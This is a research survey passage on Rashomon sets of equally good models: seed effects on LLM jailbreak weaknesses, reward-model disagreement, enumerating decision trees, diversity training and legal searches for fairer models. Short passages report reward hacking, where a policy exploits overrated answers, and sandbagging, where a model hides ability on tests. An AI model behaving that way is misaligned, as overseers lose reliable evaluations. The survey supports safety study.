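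Base models that share a recipe have much closer benchmark scores. Their average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points between seeds, and the main recipe's three base models averaged 58%. A developer with a tolerance of one or two points would usually count them as equally good, so the correlation of 0.811 is the most relevant figure for a Rashomon set. However, these scores are from before post-training, and two equally good base models could become assistants of different quality.

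### Running the same seed again

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, keeping the starting weights and text order the same. The resulting models differed almost as much as models pretrained with different seeds. After post-training, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 for models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run.

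Training runs with the same seed can differ because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding errors vary from run to run. In a short test, the weights of two such runs already differed after the first training step. By the end of a full run, the distance between the first repeat's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds. A developer who finds an unusually safe model therefore has to keep its weights, because running its seed again would probably produce a different model.

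### What this means for producing candidates

Repeating post-training with new seeds produces models that are vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks. Repeating pretraining produces more varied models, but one pretraining run in this study took about 745 GPU-hours, compared with about 30 for post-training.

Models differ slightly more in their average failure rate. As scored by the judge, this rate had a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points across post-training seeds, and variation between pretraining runs within a recipe contributed a separate 2.7. If the rates follow a bell curve, the best of ten post-training runs on one base model should fail about 3 points less often than average, and the best of ten complete training runs about 5 points less often. Both gains are small compared with the judge's average failure rate of 53%.

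Changing the post-training data also produces variety and costs less than a new pretraining run. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples with others from public sources, the models' patterns of weaknesses correlated at only 0.558 with those of earlier versions from the same pretraining run, a larger change than a new pretraining run produced. They also cite Lu and colleagues' finding that branches of one pretraining run that differed only in the last 1% of the text refused differently after identical post-training. A developer might therefore get useful variety by branching late in pretraining, but would need to check that the branches were equally capable.

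Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint can still behave very differently, as McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models did on a stress test. Fine-tuning BERT as a classifier adds an output layer with random starting weights, whereas Chang and colleagues added no new weights. This may partly explain why the two studies' results differ.

Reinforcement learning may also increase the differences, because models learn from randomly sampled answers. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs for each of two reward schemes, with a measure of how much the models' behaviour depends on their written reasoning. With rewards for accuracy, the measure was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its sign changed with the seed. The runs differed more from each other than the two reward schemes did. Six runs are too few to estimate the usual spread, but they are a reason not to assume that Chang and colleagues' near-copies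 would stay alike through reinforcement learning.

### Harmfulness and political opinions after fine-tuning

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied how fine-tuning open models on harmless instructions affects their refusals. They used models with one billion and seven billion weights, two instruction datasets and five seeds for each combination. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils. Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every case, but the amount depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, copies of the smaller model that differed only in seed scored from 0.73 to 0.82.

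Some of that gap comes from randomness in generating the answers. That randomness alone would give each score a standard deviation of at most about 2 percentage points, and five scores would typically span less than 5 points, about half the observed gap. The seed probably explains much of the rest, although this gap is the largest of many comparisons and so overstates the seed's usual effect. Fraser and colleagues had removed safety-related questions from the training data, so the data did not directly show how many refusals to keep, which is a plausible source of underspecification.

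Political opinions are another property that post-training can shift. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) post-trained three models with seven or eight billion weights on survey questions. In each dataset, some answers matched the majority view of one demographic group and the rest matched the majority view of another. After supervised fine-tuning on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers, the share of one model's partisan answers that matched the Democratic side ranged from 0% to 99%. The models also favoured whichever group's views were more common in the data, and did so more strongly than the data did.

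Liu and colleagues also found that the exaggeration was weakest when training ended with reinforcement learning, and stronger after supervised fine-tuning alone or when training ended with DPO. All the runs started from the same three published base models, so the experiment can't show how much a new pretraining run would change a model's opinions.

The same study found that models with similar opinions can differ in how easily those opinions can be changed. It compared two groups of models that leaned Republican at the end of two training stages, so a survey of the finished models would have put both groups in the same category. One intervention on the weights flipped 36% of answers in models that had been neutral after the first stage, compared with 20% in models that had leaned Republican from the start.

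### Does scale remove the differences?

If larger models trained on the same data converge on the same behaviour, the choice between seeds would matter less for frontier systems. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked for convergence in models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using five seeds per size. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. For two models with predictions p and q, the researchers measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

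Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)],

where the sum runs over all tokens s. It is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they separate.

They found four phases. For roughly the first 16 training steps, all the models treat every token as about equally likely. Up to about step 256, they learn how common each token is, and their predictions become much more alike. They then start to use context and diverge sharply until about step 2,000, although each model's predictions keep improving. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest models barely converge and finish about as different from each other as they began.

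The last phase gives some reason to expect larger models to agree more with each other. But while models converged on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", their predictions for rare words ended up further apart than at the start of training. Jailbreak prompts are unusual text, so models that agree on ordinary sentences may still respond to them differently. Fehlauer and colleagues measured only next-token predictions, and only in models without post-training.

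Chang and colleagues tested the effect of model size on jailbreaks and found no clear trend. They compared the correlation between models from the same pretraining run with that between models from different runs of one recipe. With the first judge, the gap between the two correlations was 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. With the second judge, it grew from 0.112 at the smallest size to 0.147 at the largest. The smallest models also failed on most of the prompts, so their results could differ less.

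Large models can still be sensitive to the seed in other ways. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek and changed only the seed between three runs. All three runs reliably reasoned in Greek, but they scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a reasoning benchmark. These scores measure capability, not safety. A developer with a tolerance of 2 points would have excluded the second run from the Rashomon set.

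Testing frontier models directly would require several complete pretraining runs. Even at seven billion weights, a run takes about 15,000 GPU-hours, according to Chang and colleagues. Frontier models are far larger than the models in their study and go through much more post-training, including reinforcement learning. Extra safety training could make their refusals more alike, while reinforcement learning could make them less alike. The one-billion-weight results show that models trained the same way can have different weaknesses, but not how much two frontier models would differ.

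### Reward models that agree until something optimises against them

Developers often use a reward model, which scores answers, to post-train another model. A reward model typically learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. If r(y) is its score for answer y to some prompt, it estimates the probability that people prefer answer y₂ to answer y₁ as

σ(r(y₂) − r(y₁)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the loss and the ranking of the answers unchanged, so reward models that differ only in this way are equivalent for choosing answers.

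Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, removed this ambiguity and still found important disagreements. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models by combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The largest reward models, with three billion weights, averaged 69.2% accuracy on held-out data when judging which of two assistant replies was more helpful, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time at every size, for both helpfulness and summarisation.

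Some of these disagreements may be harmless, since several of the 16 answers could be equally good. Stronger evidence of error comes from how other reward models scored the answers each model chose. Reward models with the same pretraining seed as that model scored its choices higher than those with a different seed did. This suggests that models from the same pretraining run make similar mistakes. The effect didn't disappear in larger models.

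Training a language model against a reward model makes the problem worse. The language model learns to produce whatever scores highly, including answers that the reward model overrates, and its answers become less like the examples on which the reward models agreed. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less with each other as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the language model was free to move far from its starting point.

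Combining reward models helps because they don't all make the same mistakes. In one summarisation test, Eisenstein and colleagues generated several summaries and kept the one with the highest reward. When they used a single reward model to choose, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time. Averaging the rewards from five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging those from five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%.

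Averaging reward models can't correct a mistake they all share. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness with such an average as the reward, about half of the model's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of those in the preference data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) still describes combining reward models as only a partial remedy because the models can share mistakes.

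Later work has found disagreement even among reward models that share almost all their weights. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten scoring layers trained on the same data on top of one frozen language model. Their scores differed by more than a constant. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of base model, Llama and Gemma, and finds consistent differences in the values they reward. The differences remained in new reward models trained on the same preference data. The two families differ in much more than a random seed, but the result fits the evidence that pretraining has effects that later training doesn't remove.

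Held-out accuracy is also a poor guide to which reward model to use. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports experiments in which the most accurate reward model did not necessarily produce the best language model, and the best reward model depended on which language model was being trained. One reason is that a reward model can rank answers correctly but score them almost equally, which gives the language model little to learn from.

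## How can the other members of the set be found?

A training run returns one member of the Rashomon set, so a developer who wants to choose among models has to find others. For a few small model classes, researchers can describe or list the entire set. For neural networks, they can only sample the set, and every sampling method reaches some members more easily than others.

### Describing or listing the whole set

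Ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights, is a simple exact case. Its loss is the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Semenova, Rudin and Parr showed that the Rashomon set consists of exactly those weights w for which

(w − w*)ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)(w − w*) ≤ ε.

Here w* is the best set of weights, X is the table of input data and I is the identity matrix. The solutions fill an ellipsoid centred on w*, or an ellipse if there are only two weights. In the hospital example, where a sign of disease and a scanner's smudge always occur together, a small penalty gives a long, thin ellipse. Changing the sum of the two weights raises the loss quickly, but moving weight from the sign of disease to the smudge barely raises it.

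Decision trees have no such formula. In a decision tree, the answers to yes-or-no questions about a case lead to a leaf, which gives the prediction. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth four with 20 yes-or-no features, which is too many for any computer to check one by one.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, nevertheless produced the first complete lists for real datasets. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, scores a tree by its error rate plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. It finds the lowest possible score, then multiplies it by 1 + ε to get the highest score a tree in the set can have, so the tolerance here is relative to the best score. It grows trees one question at a time and discards a partial tree as soon as no completion could stay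 within that limit.

For example, suppose the best tree has four leaves and misclassifies 10% of cases. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, its score is 0.14, and with ε = 0.1 the threshold is 0.154. If a partial tree has three leaves, some of them final, and the final ones already misclassify 13% of all cases, its score can't fall below 0.16, even if the rest of the tree makes no mistakes. The algorithm can therefore discard this partial tree and every tree that would grow from it.

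The bound becomes tighter when the data contain cases with identical features but different labels. No tree can separate such cases, so every tree misclassifies at least as many of them as have the less common label. TreeFARMS adds these unavoidable errors to the score before comparing it with the threshold. It also saves memory by grouping subtrees that have the same score.

Xin and colleagues found about 10¹² trees with scores within 15% of the best on the COMPAS criminal records. That is too many to hold in memory individually, but the algorithm can sample them at random from a compact representation. Many of these trees probably make identical predictions, since applying the same tests in a different order can sort people into the same groups.

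The complete lists also showed that other methods find few of the set's members. On the small Monk2 benchmark, TreeFARMS listed about 10⁸ trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian sampling method found 488 distinct trees, and methods that refit trees to random subsets of the data found about 20,000, equivalent to 0.02% of the number in the set. Most of the trees these other methods found weren't good enough to be members. Xin and colleagues point out that they could discover this only by listing the whole set.

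A complete list is also useful when the data change slightly. When someone removes a share k of the examples, the original list is certain to include the best tree for the remaining data if ε is at least 2k divided by the original best score. With a best score of 0.2, an ε of 20% covers the removal of any 2% of the examples, about the share Breiman removed to get a different tree.

Later algorithms make listing more practical. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that generates trees in order of quality, so a user can stop early and still have the best ones. It is up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. *ArborEnum* (2026) handles continuous features such as age directly, whereas earlier methods usually had to divide them into a few coarse ranges.

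The computation needed to list the set exactly still grows exponentially with the depth of the trees and the number of features. Heile and colleagues reduce it by using a fast approximate method to estimate how good a tree each question could lead to, and discarding the question if the estimate is worse than the threshold. This can lose some members when the estimate is too pessimistic, but in their tests it recovered almost the whole set. The running time depends on the number of good trees rather than the number of possible trees, and even a large Rashomon set may contain only about 10⁻³⁷% of the possible trees.

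With the list in hand, a developer can check every tree for fairness, simplicity or any other measurable property and keep the best.

### Sampling neural networks

Researchers can't list every good neural network, so they work with a sample. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) calls this sample an empirical Rashomon set. The most common way to build one is to retrain with new random starting weights, reject networks outside the tolerance and repeat until enough remain. This requires a full training run for each candidate and finds only the kinds of model that the training process tends to produce.

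The size of such a sample is weak evidence of the size of the full set. In experiments by Apicella and colleagues on easy image datasets, every network in a pool could fall within even a small tolerance, so the count mostly reflected how many the researchers had trained.

Another method, adversarial weight perturbation, searches for disagreement directly. It starts from a trained network and adjusts the weights to push the prediction for one input towards a different answer, while keeping the loss within the tolerance. Repeating this for many inputs and answers can uncover a lot of disagreement, but each repetition requires more training. The results also depend on the starting network and the inputs the researcher chose.

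*Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (Hsu et al., 2024) proposes a method that needs much less computation. It applies dropout after training instead of during it, for instance by setting a randomly chosen share p of the network's weights to zero. Each draw gives a new network without further training, and that network belongs to the set if its loss is still within the tolerance.

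For ridge regression with uncorrelated, standardised features, they prove that a draw lands in the Rashomon set with probability at least

1 − (1 + λ)pM/ε,

where M is an upper limit on the sum of the squared weights. With a negligible penalty λ, M = 1, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.01, at least 90% of draws are members. They prove a similar result for neural networks, but it generally requires smaller changes as the network gets wider or deeper.

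Hsu and colleagues compared the three methods on six financial and medical datasets, using networks with one hidden layer. Dropout usually found more disagreement than retraining at the same loss, and produced each model 29 to 306 times faster. On two of the datasets, the ambiguity estimated from retrained networks was close to zero, while dropout found many conflicting predictions. Adversarial perturbation found the most disagreement but took over 1,000 times as long as dropout.

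All three methods underestimate ambiguity and discrepancy, because adding members to a sample can raise these measures but never lower them. The size of the underestimate depends on the network as well as the method, so no one method is always the most accurate. For larger image classifiers, Hsu and colleagues found that dropout could produce models too close to the starting model and do worse than retraining. They suggest retraining a few times and then applying dropout to each resulting model.

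Networks with different weights may still reason in the same way. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that random variation often produces networks that rely on similar internal representations, and that changing only the final layer explores a small part of the set. Better methods exist for some network designs. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents what it calls the first approximation of a Rashomon set for computer vision, but its method covers only networks that classify images by comparing parts of each image with learned examples.

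### Training models to disagree

Random sampling may miss the model a developer wants if the training process rarely produces it. The developer can instead train several models together and penalise them for being too alike. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) do this in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, using unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. Their motivating example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could fit these photographs by recognising either the animal or the background. The two kinds of classifier would disagree on unlabelled photographs of cows in deserts.

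Lee and colleagues train one network with several output layers, called heads, which make separate predictions from shared internal features. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ).

L(fᵢ) is the ordinary loss of head i on the labelled data, so every head has to fit those data. I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much knowing one prediction reduces uncertainty about the other. R(fᵢ) penalises a head for predicting implausible proportions of each label, such as classifying every animal as a cow. λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms.

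The mutual information between predictions a and b is

Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of answers. It is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work as well, because a head could give the opposite answer to another head every time while relying on the same feature. Those two heads would have high mutual information, so this loss penalises them.

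In the hospital example, suppose the unlabelled patients come from many scanners, half of the patients have the disease, and half of the scans show the smudge, independently of the disease. Two heads that both rely on the disease then share one bit of mutual information. A disease head and a smudge head share none, so training favours one of each.

The developer then needs a few labels to choose between the heads. Lee and colleagues pick the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, obtain the correct labels and keep the head that gets the most right. In the hospital example, a label for one patient who has the disease but no smudge would be enough.

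*Diversify and Disambiguate* tested its method on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. In the training set, every waterbird had a water background and every landbird had a land background. The test set included all four combinations, and each method was scored by its accuracy on the combination it handled worst. An ensemble of two independently trained networks scored 34.8%. Training two networks independently and using labels to choose between them scored 36.0%, while the paper's method scored 82.4%. Choosing helped very little on its own, probably because both independently trained networks relied on the background.

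The method did less well on a dataset of celebrity portraits where the misleading feature only partly matched the label. It scored 55.0% on the worst-handled group. An earlier method scored 81.1% when researchers tuned it using group labels, but 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy. The new method had the advantage of needing less information, but its best possible result was worse.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define difference by what the models respond to. The input gradient of a model, ∇f(x), describes how its output changes when each part of the input x changes slightly. For each pair of models they add the penalty

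cos²(∇f₁(x), ∇f₂(x)).

The penalty is 1 when the two gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. The disease model (1, 0) and the smudge model (0, 1) therefore have a penalty of 0, while (½, ½) and (0, 1) have a penalty of ½. However, (2, −1) and (⅓, ⅔) are also perpendicular and fit the hospital's data perfectly, although neither relies on the disease alone, so the penalty makes models different but doesn't ensure that any of them is right.

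Images have so many pixels that models can satisfy the penalty by responding to different isolated pixels, which makes no useful difference to their behaviour. Teney and colleagues therefore use unlabelled images to learn how natural images vary, and add a second penalty for responding to other kinds of change. The full loss combines the average prediction loss with both penalties.

One test used collages of four small pictures, each of which was enough to determine the label during training. Ordinary training produced models that used only the easiest picture, a handwritten digit. In each of the four versions of the test, only one picture matched the label, and the ordinary models averaged 62.5% accuracy across the versions. Eight models trained with both penalties and then fine-tuned averaged 84.8%, close to the 85.5% achieved by models trained directly on the test conditions. With a version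 of the first penalty alone, training required 128 models to reach 79.2%.

These scores are for the best model on each version of the test, so a developer could achieve them only by identifying that model. The same applies to a more realistic test, which involved detecting tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. The best models averaged 82.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training. Teney and colleagues reused the internal features of an existing network for this test, so that network already contained the information needed for better predictions, but its final layer did not use it.

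A developer may need only a small labelled sample from the hospital where the model will be used to choose the best one. Accuracy on a labelled 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000 of them, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. How to choose without any labels from the new hospital remained unsolved.

### Moving along regions of equal loss

Good models often form connected regions in the space of possible weights. In the hospital example, they lie on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. A developer could start from the smudge model (0, 1) and move along this line to the disease model (1, 0) without losing accuracy at any point.

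Something similar happens in neural networks. The straight line between two separately trained networks usually passes through weights with much higher loss, but Garipov and colleagues showed in 2018 that a simple curve can often avoid them. One such curve between networks w₁ and w₂ is

(1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1. The networks at the ends stay fixed, and training adjusts the middle point θ to lower the average loss along the curve. Each point on the curve is a new candidate.

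The Hessian, a table of the loss function's second derivatives, measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction around a model. In the hospital example, the curvature is zero in the direction (1, −1), which moves weight from the smudge to the disease. A researcher can find similar flat directions in a neural network and change its weights along them to look for other members of the set.

A 2022 proposal was to use this geometry to find a model that is both accurate and interpretable. The plan was to treat the best models as a smooth, connected ridge and search for points where the ridge meets a set of simpler networks. In one such set, all the outgoing weights of a particular unit are zero, so a developer can delete the unit without changing any prediction. Repeating the search could remove many units and leave a network that is easier to understand. Early experiments traced a curve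 between two image classifiers but did not produce an interpretable network.

The proposal assumes that the ridge is smooth, which is uncertain. The usual theorem for showing that points of equal loss form a smooth surface requires a non-zero gradient, but the gradient is zero at a minimum. The best models of a large network may still form a smooth surface, but that theorem doesn't prove it. Moving in a flat direction may also fail to produce a different model, because some changes to the weights leave the network's behaviour exactly the same. And to use a connecting curve, a researcher must already have found the two members at its ends by another method.

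### Random changes to a pretrained language model

Language models raise the question of how densely good models lie around a pretrained checkpoint. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, studied this by adding random noise to every weight of a model and testing the results. If s(θ) is the score of a model with weights θ, they define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + η) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where η is random noise drawn from a bell curve. This is the probability that a random change improves the score by at least m. With m = 0, it also counts changes that leave the score the same.

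Researchers tested 500 randomly changed versions of each of several post-trained Qwen2.5 models. On school mathematics problems, none of the changed versions of the model with half a billion weights matched the original's score, while 64% of those of the model with 32 billion weights matched or beat it. On an arithmetic puzzle, the share rose from 8% for the smaller model to 60% for the larger one.

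These percentages depend on the amount of noise, since a small enough amount would leave almost every answer the same. But Gan and Isola used the same noise level for every model size, and the share of versions that improved by a clear margin also grew with size. So larger models do seem to have more good alternatives nearby, at least for a single task.

Far fewer of these alternatives would be good at every task. Gan and Isola compared scores on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that a change that helped with one task often hurt another, especially in larger models. If 60% of changes passed each of seven tests and the results were independent, only about 3% would pass all seven. The Rashomon set is also defined by the best achievable model, so a version that only matches the original may fall outside the set if a much better version exists nearby.

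Part of the improvement is only in formatting. Gan and Isola built a system that tests thousands of random changes, keeps the best 50 and takes a majority vote among their answers. With a model of three billion weights, the system gained 19.0 percentage points on the school mathematics problems by putting answers in the required format and 12.3 points by solving problems that the original model got wrong. A single changed model did substantially worse than the vote of 50, so a developer who deploys only one model would benefit less.

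These experiments did not measure safety. Gan and Isola suggest that nearby models may also differ in personality, but they did not test refusals, honesty or behaviour under pressure. Chang and colleagues found that repeating post-training left a model's weaknesses to jailbreaks mostly intact. Random noise might do the same, or it might damage the refusals that post-training added.

Some evidence suggests that adding noise to a model's weights can affect behaviour relevant to safety. Gan and Isola cite work by Tice and colleagues on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability on a test. Noise can restore the hidden ability. Gan and Isola doubt that sandbagging explains their own results, because they saw similar gains in OLMo 3, whose public training data and methods show no deliberate sandbagging.

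The method at least produces candidates with little compute. Testing 2,000 changed versions of a model with seven billion weights took 3.2 minutes on 200 processors, or about 11 processor-hours. A full pretraining run at that size takes about 15,000 processor-hours.

### What remains out of reach for frontier models

Nobody can list the Rashomon set of a frontier model, or estimate what share of it a given sample covers. New pretraining runs cost too much to produce more than a handful of candidates. Adding random noise to a checkpoint or repeating its post-training produces only models close to that checkpoint. Following curves that connect models in weight space could reach candidates further away, but only between models that the developer has already trained.

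Training for disagreement is the most direct way to look for a model that ordinary training would miss. It requires inputs on which good and bad models behave differently, and someone who can recognise the better response. A bird expert can label a photograph of a waterbird in a forest, for example. But a developer whose AI agent is doing unfamiliar work may not know which situations would reveal a difference, or which of two plausible actions is right.

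A small sample also gives little evidence about rare kinds of model. If a developer trains ten candidates independently and none has a certain dangerous trait, the training process could still produce that trait in up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence. If none of 100 candidates has the trait, the limit falls to 3%.

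## What has choosing for fairness, robustness or simplicity achieved?

Most of the evidence on choosing among equally accurate models comes from lending, health care and criminal justice, where the models are small and the data are tables of records. Simplicity has been the easiest property to get. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* reports results for models that predict loan defaults from 23 facts about people's credit history, using a dataset from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. Seven kinds of model, including an eight-layer neural network, averaged between 69.7% and 73.8% accuracy, with standard deviations of two or three points. The top score came from an additive risk model that people can read and check, and a decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. FICO had supplied the data for a competition on explaining opaque models, and the competition's organisers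 thought no readable model would be accurate enough.

The models relied on different information. Scrambling one variable, an external estimate of the person's risk, raised one tree-based model's loss by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that a large Rashomon set should contain simple models. They assume that every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two functions differ. Every ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set then contains a simple model, so a set with room for 100 non-overlapping balls contains at least 100 simple models. The assumption is plausible for noisy tabular data, where shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, but much less plausible for language models, whose abilities depend heavily on their size.

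Users may also want a particular kind of simplicity, such as a decision tree that identifies the highest-risk cases first, so that a doctor can find the most endangered patients after only a few questions. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) lists near-optimal trees of this kind. On a clinical dataset and many public benchmarks, they matched or beat other readable models.

### Fairness without a loss of accuracy

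*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) makes a similar case for fairness. If equally accurate lending models differ in the gap between men's and women's approval rates, a lender can choose the one with the smallest gap without losing accuracy. A lender who looks only at accuracy is unlikely to find that model by chance. The paper also argues that higher accuracy can come with more equally accurate models to choose from. A complex model may fit the data better because it draws a more intricate boundary between approvals and refusals, and small changes in training can then shift that boundary in more places.

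*The Rashomon Set Has It All* (2026) tests this idea on sparse decision trees, for which a computer can list the whole set, using seven measures of properties such as fairness, stability, robustness and privacy. On each measure, the set almost always contained a tree that matched or beat the best methods designed for that property. But the study tested each property separately, so the fairest tree and the most robust tree may be different. A developer who needs both would have to check whether any single tree has them.

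### Replacing a model that fails

A large set can also supply a replacement when a deployed model fails. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that slightly alter inputs so that a model gets them wrong. In the hospital example, an attacker who wants to fool the disease model (1, 0) would alter the sign of disease, x₁. This affects (½, ½) half as much as the disease model and doesn't affect the smudge model (0, 1).

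For classifiers in general, suppose an attacker alters the data to fool a model g, and f is a possible replacement. Their error rates L on the altered data satisfy

|L(f) − L(g)| ≤ H(f, g),

where H is the share of altered inputs on which f and g disagree. A replacement that nearly always agrees with g will therefore fail along with it. Disagreement makes a better result possible but doesn't guarantee one. Nor does surviving an attack show that a model reasons well, since the smudge model survives this one and is still medically worthless.

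Hsu and colleagues altered inputs to fool the best tree in each of several Rashomon sets, then gave those inputs to the other trees. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on ordinary data tended to do better on the altered inputs. An operator could switch to one of these trees without retraining. An attacker who knows several of the trees could try to fool them all at once, but this takes much more computation, and sometimes no alteration fools them all.

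However, disclosing many models creates a privacy risk. A single small tree reveals little about its training data, but a collection of different trees reveals more. Hsu and colleagues built Rashomon sets from 100 records and gave up to 200 trees to a program that tries to reconstruct the records. The reconstructions improved with more trees, and trees that differed widely revealed more than similar ones. So the variety that makes replacement useful also makes disclosure riskier. Hsu and colleagues suggest that organisations keep a varied set for internal use and publish only a few representative models, which would leave outside auditors with less to examine.

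As with Xin and colleagues' lists of trees, a set computed once can remain useful when the data change slightly. If K of n examples change, every classifier whose error was within ε of the best is still within ε + 2K/n of the new best. Hsu and colleagues prove a similar result for small changes in the population, but a move to a hospital with different scanners is probably too large a change for their result to apply.

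### The proposed legal duty to search

US discrimination law gives companies a reason to look for fairer models. Under the disparate-impact doctrine, a practice in lending, housing or employment can be illegal because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. A plaintiff might first show that a bank approves fewer women than men. The bank can reply that its model is a business necessity because it predicts defaults accurately. The plaintiff can still win by producing an alternative that serves the bank equally well with a smaller disparity. When the alternative is another model, researchers call it a less discriminatory algorithm.

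In discrimination lawsuits, the burden of finding a fairer model that is equally accurate usually falls on the plaintiff, who rarely has the data or expertise. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, in *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), describe a proposal by Black and other scholars to shift that burden to companies. Since equally accurate models with different disparities usually exist, a company would have to make a reasonable search for a fairer model before deploying its own. Some businesses, mostly financial institutions, already search, but the quality of their searches varies.

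Regulators supported such searches for a time. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2024 to look for less discriminatory alternatives, and New Jersey's attorney general issued guidance on algorithmic discrimination in January 2025. Later that year, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact liability a low priority. Dai and colleagues argued in November 2025 that the written law had not changed and that companies could still be liable. An executive order can't repeal a statute or bind state regulators, but this one removes much of the federal pressure to search.

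### Limits on finding a fairer model

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) examines the reasons, some of them statistical, that a company might give for not having found a fairer model. After deployment, a court can see whom a lender's model approved, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. The court might therefore measure accuracy on the lender's old data and disparity on its new applicants. A plaintiff could then propose a rule that approves exactly the people in the old data who repaid and all of the new applicants. If no two applicants are identical, this absurd rule has perfect measured accuracy and no measured disparity.

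Laufer and colleagues conclude that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm can't work. They propose asking whether one could reasonably expect an alternative model to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with a significantly smaller disparity. A court would have to consider, for instance, whether the plaintiff's model is so complex that it has probably memorised the data.

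Another problem is that a company may have two models that look equally fair before deployment, choose one arbitrarily, and learn from data on later applicants that the other was fairer. Judging the company on those data would punish it for something it couldn't have known, but ignoring them could leave the less fair model in use. Laufer and colleagues leave this conflict for courts to resolve.

A company might also argue that fairness necessarily costs accuracy. If more people in one group would repay, a perfectly accurate model approves more of that group. Laufer and colleagues measure a model's utility as its true positive rate minus λ times its false positive rate, where λ is the relative cost of wrongly approving someone. They prove that an equally useful rule with no disparity exists exactly when the original model's utility is at most

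U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋](b₁ − b₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group who would repay, where b₁ is larger than b₂. In the whole population, n₊ people would repay and n₋ would not.

Suppose 15 of the 35 people in group 1 and 5 of the 15 in group 2 would repay. With λ = 1, the threshold U* is 0.952. A model that approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't has a utility of only 0.6, so an equally useful rule with no disparity exists. Real models rarely come close to the threshold, which makes the trade-off a weak defence. However, the proof allows rules that use the true outcomes and make some decisions at random, and a company may have no way to train such a rule.

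Laufer and colleagues show that deciding whether a fairer rule of equal utility exists is NP-complete even with full knowledge of the population, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. People with identical features must get the same decision, which makes the search resemble choosing numbers from a list to reach an exact total. But they also give an efficient method that comes as close to the fairest rule as a company likes. If the law requires an alternative to be significantly fairer, a company with full knowledge of the population couldn't claim that finding one is too hard to compute. Most companies have only a sample of the population, and the result doesn't guarantee that they can learn such a rule from it.

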